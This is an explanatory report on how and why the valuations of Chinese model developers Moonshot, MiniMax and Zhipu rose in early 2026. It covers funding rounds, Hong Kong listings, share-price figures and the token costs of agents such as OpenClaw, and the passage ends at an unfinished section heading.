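# The rise in the valuations of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu in early 2026

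## Who are Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and where did they stand before 2026?

Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Investors raised the valuations of all three several-fold over the winter of 2025–26. Moonshot, a private company, sold new shares in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.3 billion. By March 2026, news outlets citing unnamed sources reported that it was in talks at a valuation of about $18 billion. MiniMax and Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and were soon valued at roughly $30–40 billion each. The companies' sales were tiny by comparison. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79 million for the year.

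The Chinese press counts Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu among six "AI tigers", start-ups that set out to build general-purpose models in competition with much larger firms such as Alibaba and Baidu. Of the other three, Baichuan had turned to healthcare and 01.AI to legal and gaming software by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu were still training their own large models.

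### Three different businesses

Zhipu, the oldest of the three, began in 2019 as a company incubated by Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). One of its founders, Tang Jie, ran a laboratory at the university. The company also goes by Z.ai, and its Hong Kong shares are listed under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its model series is called GLM.

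Most of Zhipu's revenue came from large organisations in China. In the draft prospectus for its listing, the company reported more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025. In the first half of that year it earned 84.8% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, which lets a bank, for example, use a model on confidential records without sending them elsewhere. Mainland Chinese customers accounted for 88% of that installation revenue. Zhipu records the revenue from an installation when the customer accepts delivery, so each year's sales depend heavily on that year's contracts. Its five largest customers supplied 40% of revenue. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy that Zhipu used for the prospectus, ranked it first among China's independent model developers by 2024 revenue, with 6.6% of the market. But that market was worth only 5.3 billion yuan that year, or about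 $740 million. Zhipu had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight private rounds, from backers that included Alibaba, Tencent and local state funds.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, targeted consumers, mostly outside China. Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO to Raise $538 Million* names Yan Junjie, Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong as its founders. Yan, who runs the company, had been an executive at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* dates the company's start to December 2021, while DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm MiniMax targets up to $539m in Hong Kong IPO* puts it in early 2022. Its early investors included Alibaba, Tencent, the games company miHoYo, and the venture firms Hillhouse, HongShan and IDG.

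MiniMax's models produce video, speech and music as well as text. Users of its Talkie app chat with virtual characters, and users of Hailuo AI make video clips. In its draft prospectus, MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025 and about 1.77 million paying users, up from about 650,000 in 2024. Customers outside mainland China supplied 73.1% of revenue. Press coverage often led with 212 million users, as in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, but that figure includes everyone who has ever used the products. The apps earn money from subscriptions, virtual items and advertising. MiniMax also sells developers access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software call the models directly.

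Moonshot built its business around one chatbot, Kimi. Yang Zhilin founded the company in Beijing in 2023 with three fellow Tsinghua alumni, Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025). As a student, Yang had worked in the laboratory of Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and became known for his research on language models. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that five investors in Yang's previous start-up, Recurrent AI, began arbitration over Moonshot, alleging that he and Zhang had started raising money for Moonshot before they had the necessary waivers.

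Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, first attracted users because it could take in long texts at once, up to 200,000 Chinese characters at its launch in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. Moonshot advertised heavily and claimed 36 million monthly users by November 2024. It raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 from investors including Alibaba and Tencent.

Moonshot offers its basic chatbot for free and charges for subscriptions with larger allowances. Like MiniMax, it also charges for API access by the token. A token is a small unit of text, about four Latin letters or one Chinese character, and customers pay for both the tokens they send and the tokens the model generates. In September 2025, according to The Wire China, a million tokens cost $3.10 on the latest version of Moonshot's K2 model and $11.25 on OpenAI's standard model.

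Token counts matter more when a model works as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Zhipu's AutoGLM, for example, operates phone apps and websites for its user. At each step, the model must read the current state of the task and write its next move, so one task can use far more tokens than a question and answer in a chat.

### The DeepSeek shock

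DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as the leading American models on many reasoning tests, and DeepSeek had put the cost of its base model's final training run at only $5.6 million. Investors took that figure as a sign that Nvidia's best chips were already obsolete and that the big American technology companies had overspent on data centres, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026). On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the most any American company had ever lost in a day. Investors' fears turned out to be misplaced, and spending on AI data centres kept rising.

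DealStreetAsia credited DeepSeek's rise with drawing investors to China's AI sector in 2025, the year MiniMax and Zhipu prepared their listings.

DeepSeek's success hurt Kimi badly, at least at first. Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek's Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget* reported that DeepSeek's chatbot reached 35 million daily users within a few weeks, without paid promotion. Moonshot had spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024. It had also released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, but hardly anyone noticed. In February 2025 the company paused advertising on several Android channels and ended its deals with outside advertising platforms.

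*Moonshot AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that Kimi's monthly audience fell 55%, from more than 20 million to roughly 9 million by the end of 2025. The direction of the change is much better established than its size. Measured from the 36 million that Moonshot claimed in late 2024, the fall would be 75%. But The Wire China cited a tracking website that counted 50 million web and app users worldwide in August 2025. These counts measure different things, and none comes from an audited document.

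The loss of users also changed Moonshot's goals. Investors' attention had shifted from audience size back to model quality, Caixin Global reported, and Moonshot dropped its K1 model to concentrate on a more ambitious successor. That model, K2, came out in July 2025 with a trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Moonshot's engineers drew heavily on DeepSeek's design, and the company followed DeepSeek in releasing an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (also called weights) and run it. The American hosting companies Fireworks AI and Together AI offer Kimi models on their own machines, so customers can use Kimi without buying from Moonshot. Moonshot loses some sales this way, but it also reaches foreign developers who might never have used its Chinese chatbot.

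A new version, K2 Thinking, followed in November. The Star's *China's Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several benchmarks. By the end of 2025, Moonshot had far fewer users than a year earlier, but it had a much stronger product to sell to programmers.

The valuations multiplied only in the first months of 2026, about a year after the DeepSeek shock, so the shock is unlikely to explain the rise by itself. Moonshot's mid-2024 funding round valued it at about $3.3 billion. The Wire China was still giving that figure in September 2025, eight months after R1, because the company had not raised money since. The December round valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion, 30% more than in mid-2024. MiniMax's valuation rose somewhat faster. DealStreetAsia cited a July 2025 Reuters report of a likely valuation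 of $4 billion at listing, and by December the company was seeking up to $6.5 billion. DeepSeek can help explain why investors were looking at Chinese model developers, but something more recent has to explain why they would pay four times as much for Moonshot in March as in December.

### How the press states value and revenue

The headlines about these companies mix several different quantities, and some of the apparent gaps between them are only differences of definition.

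When investors buy new shares in a private company, they and the company agree on a pre-money valuation, which is its value before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds that cash. Moonshot's $4.3 billion valuation was post-money, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that MEXC's *Dark Side of the Moon Lands $500M Series C Led by IDG* carried. The round brought in $500 million, so the pre-money valuation was $3.8 billion. When one round follows another, part of any rise in the post-money valuation is the money that investors have just put in.

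The value of a listed company usually means its market value, which is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that their owners cannot yet sell. In its listing, Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 each and raised a little over HK$4.3 billion. At that price, all of Zhipu's shares were worth about HK$51 billion, or $6.55 billion, according to Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Global Offering and HK Listing* (2026). This valuation of the whole company was based on the price buyers paid for less than a tenth of it.

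Revenue figures are also easy to misread. Audited accounts record what a company earned over a past year or half-year, but young software companies prefer to quote annualised revenue (ARR), which is recent recurring sales, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year. *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March 2026, citing unnamed people quoted by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. By the usual method, one month with about $8.3 million of recurring sales is enough to produce that figure. ARR is the company's own measure, and it matches a year's revenue only if customers keep paying at the same rate. It would also be a poor measure of Zhipu's installation work, because a customer who has accepted a delivered model does not automatically buy another the next month.

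A company's price-to-sales multiple is its value divided by its yearly revenue. Sacra, for example, puts Moonshot's reported valuation of $50 billion in October 2026 at roughly 50 times its annualised revenue for August. The multiple would be far higher if it were based on actual sales over the previous twelve months, because Moonshot had been growing so quickly. Two multiples are comparable only if both use the same kind of revenue.

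### The position on 31 December 2025

On December 31, 2025, Yang Zhilin told Moonshot's staff in a letter, which soon reached the press, that the company had closed its $500 million funding round and held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash. IDG Capital led the round with $150 million. The existing backers Alibaba, Tencent and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, also bought more shares, according to TechNode's *IDG leads $500M Series C for Moonshot AI, oversubscribed by Alibaba, Tencent* (2025). Yang planned to spend the money on chips and on training the next large model, K3.

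According to The Star, the letter also reported that overseas API revenue had quadrupled between September and November and that the number of paying users worldwide had grown by 170% a month. The press accounts gave no absolute figures for either. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad* pointed out that Moonshot had begun charging for K2 only in October. Revenue may therefore have quadrupled from a very small base.

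Yang told his staff that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term". An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Moonshot could afford to wait. According to LatePost, MiniMax had reported 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, and Zhipu only 2.55 billion at the end of June. Zhipu had lost almost that much in the first half of 2025.

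Both rivals were already selling shares. Zhipu had opened its offering on 30 December and expected to start trading on 8 January, according to the broker uSMART's *AI Large-Model Developer Knowledge Atlas Launches Hong Kong Listing*. MiniMax opened its offering on the day of Yang's letter and expected to start trading on 9 January. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) called the offering a critical test of investors' appetite for the sector.

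## How far and how fast did the valuations rise?

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax's followed a day later. The offer prices were HK$116.20 for Zhipu and HK$165 for MiniMax. By 20 February the shares had risen to HK$725 and HK$970, about six times the offer price in both cases. Moonshot's valuation rose about 4.2-fold between December and March, but the March figure was still under discussion.

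The table below lists the main figures in order. The conversions use HK$7.8 and 6.9 yuan to the dollar, close to the rates in CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). Market values marked "about" are the share price multiplied by an estimated number of shares. The estimate for Zhipu is roughly 440 million shares, which is its HK$51 billion valuation at the offer divided by HK$116.20. The estimate for MiniMax is a little over 300 million, based on Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026), which put the company above HK$120 billion on 12 January, when its shares closed at about HK$398.

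| Date | Company | Local currency | US dollars | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Moonshot | about 30 billion yuan | $4.3 billion | Closed private round, from press reports |
| 8 January | Zhipu | HK$116.20 a share; HK$51 billion | $6.6 billion | Offer price, from listing documents |
| 9 January | MiniMax | HK$165 a share; about HK$50 billion | $6.5 billion | Offer price, from listing documents |
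| 9 January | MiniMax | HK$345 a share; about HK$105 billion | about $14 billion | First closing price |
| 12 January | Zhipu | over HK$90 billion | over $11.5 billion | Market value at the close |
| 12 January | MiniMax | over HK$120 billion | over $15 billion | Market value at the close |
| 19 January | Moonshot | about 33 billion yuan | $4.8 billion | Talks, from unnamed sources |
| 12 February | Zhipu | HK$402 a share; about HK$177 billion | about $23 billion | Closing price |
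| 16 February | Zhipu | HK$226.5 billion | $29 billion | Market value |
| 16 February | MiniMax | HK$265.6 billion | $34 billion | Market value |
| 17 February | Moonshot | about 69 billion yuan | $10 billion | Target in talks, from unnamed sources |
| 20 February | Zhipu | HK$725 a share; about HK$319 billion | about $41 billion | Share price |
| 20 February | MiniMax | HK$970 a share; about HK$300 billion | about $38 billion | Share price |
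| 14 March | Moonshot | about 124 billion yuan | about $18 billion | Talks, from unnamed sources |
| March high | MiniMax | near HK$1,330 a share; over HK$400 billion | over $51 billion | Share price |
| 26 March | Zhipu and MiniMax | about HK$310 billion each | about $40 billion each | Market values, rounded in the press |

The kinds of figure in the last column are not equally reliable. A figure from talks is a price that a company and investors are discussing, and either side can still walk away. The unnamed sources for these figures may want the company to look expensive. Such figures can also be too low. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot AI to close on another massive funding round* (2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that Moonshot would very soon close a round at $4.8 billion. Within a month, the price under discussion was $10 billion.

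A closed round is better evidence, because investors have paid the price. But a handful of investors agree on that price in private, and they pay it for only a small part of the company. An investment of $700 million at a post-money valuation of $10 billion buys 7% of the shares, and nobody has offered that price for the other 93%.

Share prices are public and come from sales on every trading day, so there is little doubt about what buyers paid, but they can change a great deal within hours. *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42% on 12 February before closing 29% up at HK$402. That was 9% below the day's peak of around HK$442.

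### Zhipu and MiniMax

How much these shares gained depends heavily on the starting point. MiniMax closed its first day of trading at more than double its offering price. At HK$970 on 20 February, its shares were worth 5.9 times the offering price and 2.8 times the first close. At the March high, they were worth about 8.1 times the offering price and 3.9 times the first close.

Zhipu's shares rose much less than MiniMax's on their first day. According to Lv, they more than tripled between that day and 12 February, so they cannot have cost more than about HK$134 on the first day, some 15% above the offer price. By 20 February they had risen 6.2-fold from the offer price and at least 5.4-fold from the first day. People who bought Zhipu's shares on the exchange could therefore make almost the whole gain, unlike those who bought MiniMax's.

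Press reports often don't state the starting price from which they measure a gain. Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026) reported on 16 February that MiniMax and Zhipu had both risen at least 300% since their listings. For MiniMax, that is true only if the gain is measured from the offer price, since the stock had risen about 150% from its first close.

The rise was also uneven. Most of Zhipu's gains came in two bursts, although Cheng, in *Moonshot AI sparks investor frenzy as Z.ai and MiniMax reset valuation benchmarks*, described "steady gains" since the listings. Zhipu's shares jumped 31.4% to about HK$205 on 12 January, their third day of trading. Bloomberg's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026) reported a record of HK$492 on Friday 13 February, after a gain of around 120% in the week. That implies a price of about HK$224 the Friday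 before, little higher than on 12 January.

Zhipu's shares gained less than 10% in nearly four weeks, then more than tripled in the next two. This second rise began in the week Zhipu released a new model, GLM-5. On 16 February, the last session before the Lunar New Year holiday, the company's market value was HK$226.5 billion, or about HK$515 a share. When the exchange reopened on 20 February, the price rose about 40% to HK$725. That session added more than HK$90 billion to Zhipu's market value, which was more than the whole company was worth at the offer price.

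MiniMax's shares rose a little more smoothly. Its market value implies a price of roughly HK$490 a share on 6 February, up from HK$398 on 12 January. The shares gained around 40% over the following week and another 25% on 16 February. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies listed in Hong Kong, hardly moved in the week when Zhipu more than doubled, so investors were not simply buying technology shares in general.

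Share prices rose far above brokers' estimates. According to Caixin's January article, Soochow Securities valued Zhipu at about HK$51 billion and Citic Securities valued MiniMax at about HK$53 billion, both close to the valuations at the offer prices. By 12 January the market valued Zhipu at about 1.8 times Soochow's estimate and MiniMax at about 2.3 times Citic's. JPMorgan was more optimistic, naming the two companies as its top picks and setting a year-end target of HK$400 for Zhipu's shares, which passed it on 12 February. Bloomberg suggested that thin trading might be amplifying the price swings.

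At the prices of 20 February, Zhipu was worth about HK$319 billion and MiniMax about HK$300 billion, or roughly HK$620 billion ($79 billion) together. Some reports say that their combined value passed HK$300 billion that day, which is about half the true figure. The share counts used here are estimates, but errors in them could not explain so large a difference, and the market values that CnTechPost gave for the two companies just before the holiday already add up to HK$492 billion. The reports probably mistook the value that each company had reached, or nearly reached, for the total.

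The shares also fell between their highs. On 14 March, Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* put the two companies' recent market values between $30 billion and $40 billion. Zhipu had been worth about $41 billion on 20 February, so it had fallen at least slightly. At $30 billion, Zhipu's shares would have cost about HK$530, 27% less than on 20 February, and MiniMax's would have been down about a fifth from the same date. Bloomberg gave one range for both companies, so it is impossible to tell how far each had fallen.

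MiniMax's shares reached a high near HK$1,330 in March, which Bloomberg's range does not include. That price valued the company at more than $51 billion, and at one point it was worth more than Baidu, one of China's oldest internet companies. On 26 March, Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026) put MiniMax and Zhipu at approximately $40 billion each. That is close to Zhipu's valuation on 20 February. It implies a MiniMax share price of about HK$1,000, more than a fifth below the March high but six times the offer price.

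### Moonshot

Moonshot had no daily share price, so outsiders learned of changes in its valuation only when news of a deal or talks got out. It started the year fairly close to its rivals. Its December valuation of $4.3 billion was about two-thirds of what Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth at their offer prices a week or so later.

The $4.8 billion valuation that CNBC reported in January may reflect new investment rather than a higher share price. It was $500 million above December's post-money valuation, which is the increase that another $500 million of investment at the same share price would produce. Later Chinese accounts list a $500 million round in January but disagree on its price.

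The first large step came in February. Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation*, published on 17 February, reported that the company had opened talks in late January to satisfy investor demand. Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had already committed more than $700 million to the first part of the round. Moonshot was targeting a $10 billion valuation, but Bloomberg's sources were not certain that it could reach it. According to CnTechPost, the Chinese outlet China Star Market reported the same day that the first part of the round had already pushed the valuation past $10 billion and that a further round at $10–12 billion had begun.

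By 14 March, Bloomberg's sources were saying that Moonshot had secured the $700 million at a valuation of $10 billion. Two separate reports support that figure, but both rely on people or outlets outside the company, and a Moonshot spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

Cheng's article, which KrASIA translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, put this valuation at $100 billion. That must be a mistake for $10 billion, because the article also called the new price "more than a twofold increase" in two months, which fits a rise from $4.3 billion to $10 billion. Chinese speakers count large sums in units of 100 million, so a translator can easily add or drop a zero.

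According to the same article, Moonshot had used rolling fundraising since mid-2025, taking new investment in stages at rising prices rather than negotiating one large round every year or two. One of Cheng's sources described the market values of Zhipu and MiniMax as an "anchor" for pricing private model developers. The dates fit that account, since Moonshot opened its talks about three weeks after the two listings and its price rose again after its rivals' shares surged in February.

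On 14 March, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot had started discussions to raise as much as $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. That is 4.2 times the earlier $4.3 billion, so Bloomberg's "more than quadrupling" in three months is correct. The valuation rose about 2.3-fold from $4.3 billion to $10 billion, then 1.8-fold to $18 billion.

Moonshot's existing shareholders would have gained somewhat less than the 4.2-fold rise in its valuation, because part of that rise came from new cash. If the $10 billion valuation included the $700 million just invested, and the $18 billion valuation excluded the money still being raised, the December shareholders would own 93% of an $18 billion company. Their holdings would be worth about $16.7 billion, or 3.9 times as much as in December. The multiple would be lower still if Moonshot also sold shares in other rounds in January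 and February, as some accounts say.

Even at $18 billion, Moonshot had lost ground to MiniMax and Zhipu. It had once been worth about two-thirds as much as either, but this fell to about a third in mid-February before recovering to roughly half in March. On 26 March, Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that Moonshot was considering a Hong Kong listing of its own and had spoken to the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs. The plan was at an early stage, had no date and might not go ahead. Less than three months earlier, Yang Zhilin had told his staff that the company was in no hurry to list.

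### Did Moonshot close a round at $18 billion?

The raise of up to $1 billion was still under negotiation on 26 March. Reports from May onwards contradict one another about what happened to it next.

On 7 May, Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* reported that Moonshot had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion, based on a statement from HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors. Meituan's venture arm led the round and confirmed that it had taken part. A month later, Bloomberg Law's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) specified that the $20 billion valuation included the new investment. The pre-money valuation was therefore $18 billion, the same as in March.

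The match could be a coincidence, since the March reports did not specify whether $18 billion was pre-money or post-money. But Bloomberg's May article supports the same conclusion, as it listed the $700 million as raised and the $1 billion only as money that Moonshot had "sought".

The running totals are also inconsistent with a separate $1 billion round in March or April. TechNode's *Kimi reportedly nears 2 billion funding round at over 20 billion valuation* (2026), summarising a report by LatePost, counted three rounds in January and February totalling $1.9 billion. With the new $2 billion, it put the total at more than $3.9 billion. A separate $1 billion round would have raised that to about $4.9 billion.

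Three later accounts differ. Forkast, a news site, wrote in the summer that Moonshot had raised $1 billion at an $18 billion valuation in May. Its chronology is unreliable, because it also dated the round at a $10 billion valuation to January, and Bloomberg's sources said talks began only late that month. 龙, in *报道：月之暗面启动新一轮融资、剑指300亿美元估值，半年估值翻七倍*, a Chinese-language article from June, listed rounds of $500 million, $700 million and $700 million in January and February, and said the valuation rose from $10 billion to about $18 billion over that period. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's reports that Moonshot was still looking for investors at an $18 billion valuation in late March. 节点AI (2026), in *半年估值暴涨近7倍，月之暗面再启20亿美元融资*, dated the second $700 million round to March.

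The main uncertainty is when Moonshot raised that second $700 million, and at what valuation. It may well have been the round at $10–12 billion that China Star Market reported in February. If part of it closed in March instead, some investors could have bought in at a valuation nearer $18 billion before the Meituan-led round. No public filing shows which happened, because Moonshot is a private company and did not publish the terms of its rounds.

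Most likely, the March talks grew into the May round and no separate $1 billion raise closed at $18 billion. The May announcement also came before the deal closed. The Next Web (2026) cautioned on 7 May that the round had not formally closed and that Moonshot had not confirmed the valuation. On 8 June, Bloomberg's sources still described the round as on the verge of closing. Wallstreetcn's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* did not report until 30 June that the deal had recently closed. Investors paid roughly the price reported in March, but completed the deal about three months later.

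## What made demand for the companies' models jump?

While the valuations were rising, many people began running language models as agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. The best-known agent program was OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released for free in November 2025. In its March report on Moonshot's fundraising, Bloomberg named OpenClaw's success as one cause of the rush to invest in Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax also released new models intended for agents between late January and 12 February.

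### How OpenClaw works

*'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a harness. It runs on the user's own computer and links a language model of the user's choice to email, calendars, messaging apps and other software. If the user asks for replies to the morning's emails, OpenClaw sends the model this request, along with instructions for splitting a goal into smaller steps. The model answers with an action, such as opening the first message. OpenClaw carries it out and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model has finished. OpenClaw also keeps a memory of earlier work. The user normally pays the model's supplier for all the tokens used.

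OpenClaw included Chinese models early on. On 30 January, it began offering Moonshot's new Kimi K2.5 model for free and added support for MiniMax, according to The Star's *‘Value for money’* (2026).

The craze came later in China, where the American think tank CFR dates the surge in adoption to March. On one Friday that month, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw. Users called this "raising a lobster", after the program's logo. *Lobster buffet* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm SecurityScorecard that use in China had overtaken that in the United States by 12 March. According to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026), people from students to retirees were spending large sums on tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax released their own versions of OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and MaxClaw. Kimi Claw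 runs on Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot gets its users' business.

Some of this enthusiasm may not have lasted. An agent with access to someone's email can delete messages or leak private data. Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* describes a backlash from self-styled "lobster victims".

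### Why agents use so many tokens

At every step of a task, the harness sends the model the whole history so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 60,000 at the thirtieth. Over the thirty steps it reads 930,000 tokens, although the finished record contains only 60,000.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this effect in programming. They ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with four attempts at each problem. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Most of the difference came from input, the text the model reads.

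Simpler jobs use fewer tokens, but reading can still account for most of the cost. *Understanding OpenClaw's Token Usage*, by the cloud company Phala, reports tests of OpenClaw on everyday tasks. Writing and testing a small piece of software cost about 3 cents, while fetching and summarising a Wikipedia article cost 18 cents. At the price Phala paid, 18 cents buys about 144,000 input tokens.

Token prices matter much more at these volumes. Hardly anyone will switch models to save a fraction of a cent on a chat, but someone who runs an agent all day will notice the difference in price.

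The model must also be reliable enough to finish the job, so a company whose model is cheap but unreliable gains little from the growth of agents. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 21% of thirty-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 74%. Agents can often correct their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but a small improvement in a model can still make a large difference to how many tasks an agent completes.

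### What one task costs

Bai and colleagues give a sample estimate of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens (the text the model writes) for a difficult programming job, repairing how a large program compares version numbers. The table applies list prices to that job. The prices for OpenAI's GPT-5 are the ones Bai and colleagues used. The prices for MiniMax's M2.5, which came in a fast version called Lightning and a slower standard one, come from SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型*.

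| | GPT-5 | M2.5-Lightning | M2.5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $1.25 | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| Price per million output tokens | $10.00 | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| Cost of 1.25 million input tokens | $1.56 | $0.38 | $0.19 |
| Cost of 18,500 output tokens | $0.19 | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| Total | $1.75 | $0.42 | $0.21 |

GPT-5 costs about four times as much as Lightning and eight times as much as the standard version. Running twenty such jobs a day for a month would cost about $1,050 with GPT-5 and $250 with Lightning.

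The table leaves out discounts for repeated text. OpenAI charged a tenth of the normal price for input that its computers had recently processed. If nine-tenths of the input qualified, the GPT-5 bill would fall from $1.75 to about 48 cents, and MiniMax would need a similar discount to keep its price lead.

The table also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, and they may not. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Moonshot's older Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and it solved the fewest problems of the eight models. MiniMax reported that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified. If M2.5 needed that many for the job in the table, with the same mix of input and output, Lightning would cost about $1.16, which is a third less than GPT-5 rather than a quarter as much.

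The Chinese models were clearly cheaper, though GPT-5 was also cheap by American standards. According to Build Fast with AI, a training company, a million output tokens cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $3 on Kimi K2.5. Individual users reported wider gaps. VentureBeat quotes a podcast host who put the cost of a task at $0.15 on M2.5 and $3.00 on Claude Opus 4.6. The founder of the software company 53AI, cited in Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026), said that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) on a Chinese model and $9 on a foreign one. A factor of four to eight is easier to defend than that 64-fold difference, which is far more than list prices alone would produce.

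### The new models

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January. The model can interpret images as well as text, and Moonshot designed it to work as an agent. About two weeks later, Zhipu's GLM-5 replaced it as the highest-ranked open-weight model on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis.

Zhipu launched GLM-5 on 11 February. According to Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS up 40%, MINIMAX-WP up 25%, the chip sector also soared* (2026), the model has 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as its predecessor. It uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Zhipu also adopted a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computing needed for long texts, which is useful for agents because they reread so much. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5 came close to Claude Opus 4.5 at practical programming.

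A day later, MiniMax released M2.5, which uses only about 10 billion parameters per token. MiniMax reported that the model solved 80.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and scored 76.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. It presented M2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest large model.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that by October 2026, the five most-used models on the online marketplace OpenRouter included none from Moonshot or MiniMax and only one from Zhipu, the newer GLM 5.3 Flash.

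### The share jump of 11–12 February

When Zhipu launched GLM-5, it also raised the price of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by 30%. Its shares closed up 29% on 12 February, and MiniMax's rose by more than 21% during trading that day.

Zhipu's shares were already climbing before they gained 29% to reach HK$402. That gain implies a close of about HK$312 on 11 February, 39% above the roughly HK$224 of Friday 6 February. One possible reason for the earlier rise is a model called Pony Alpha. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5*, says that OpenRouter began offering Pony Alpha on 6 February, free and without naming its developer. The model reached the top of OpenRouter's popularity rankings the following week, and Zhipu then told Lv that it was GLM-5. Some investors may have guessed this earlier, but there is no direct evidence that they traded on it.

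Other news could also have lifted the shares that week. Bloomberg mentioned that Zhipu had hired advisers for a possible second listing in Shanghai and that investors expected a new DeepSeek model over the Lunar New Year holiday. JPMorgan's endorsement of both companies may have helped.

MiniMax's shares rose even though it was selling its new model cheaply, which suggests that investors wanted more than higher prices. Shares in Chinese chip companies also jumped. Iluvatar CoreX rose by up to 25% that afternoon and Biren by nearly 10%, although neither makes language models. The simplest explanation is that investors expected agents to need much more computing power, whoever supplied the model.

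Investors were betting on demand that had barely begun in China. The queues outside Tencent's offices came several weeks after Zhipu's shares jumped, so they cannot have caused the jump. But programmers were already using OpenClaw in February, and Lv mentioned in an article on the jump that GLM-5 could run it.

The March craze lifted MiniMax's shares more than Zhipu's. MiniMax's shares gained 27.4% in the week before 14 March, according to Gordon. Zhipu was worth less on 14 March than on 20 February.

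### How much of the demand was paid for?

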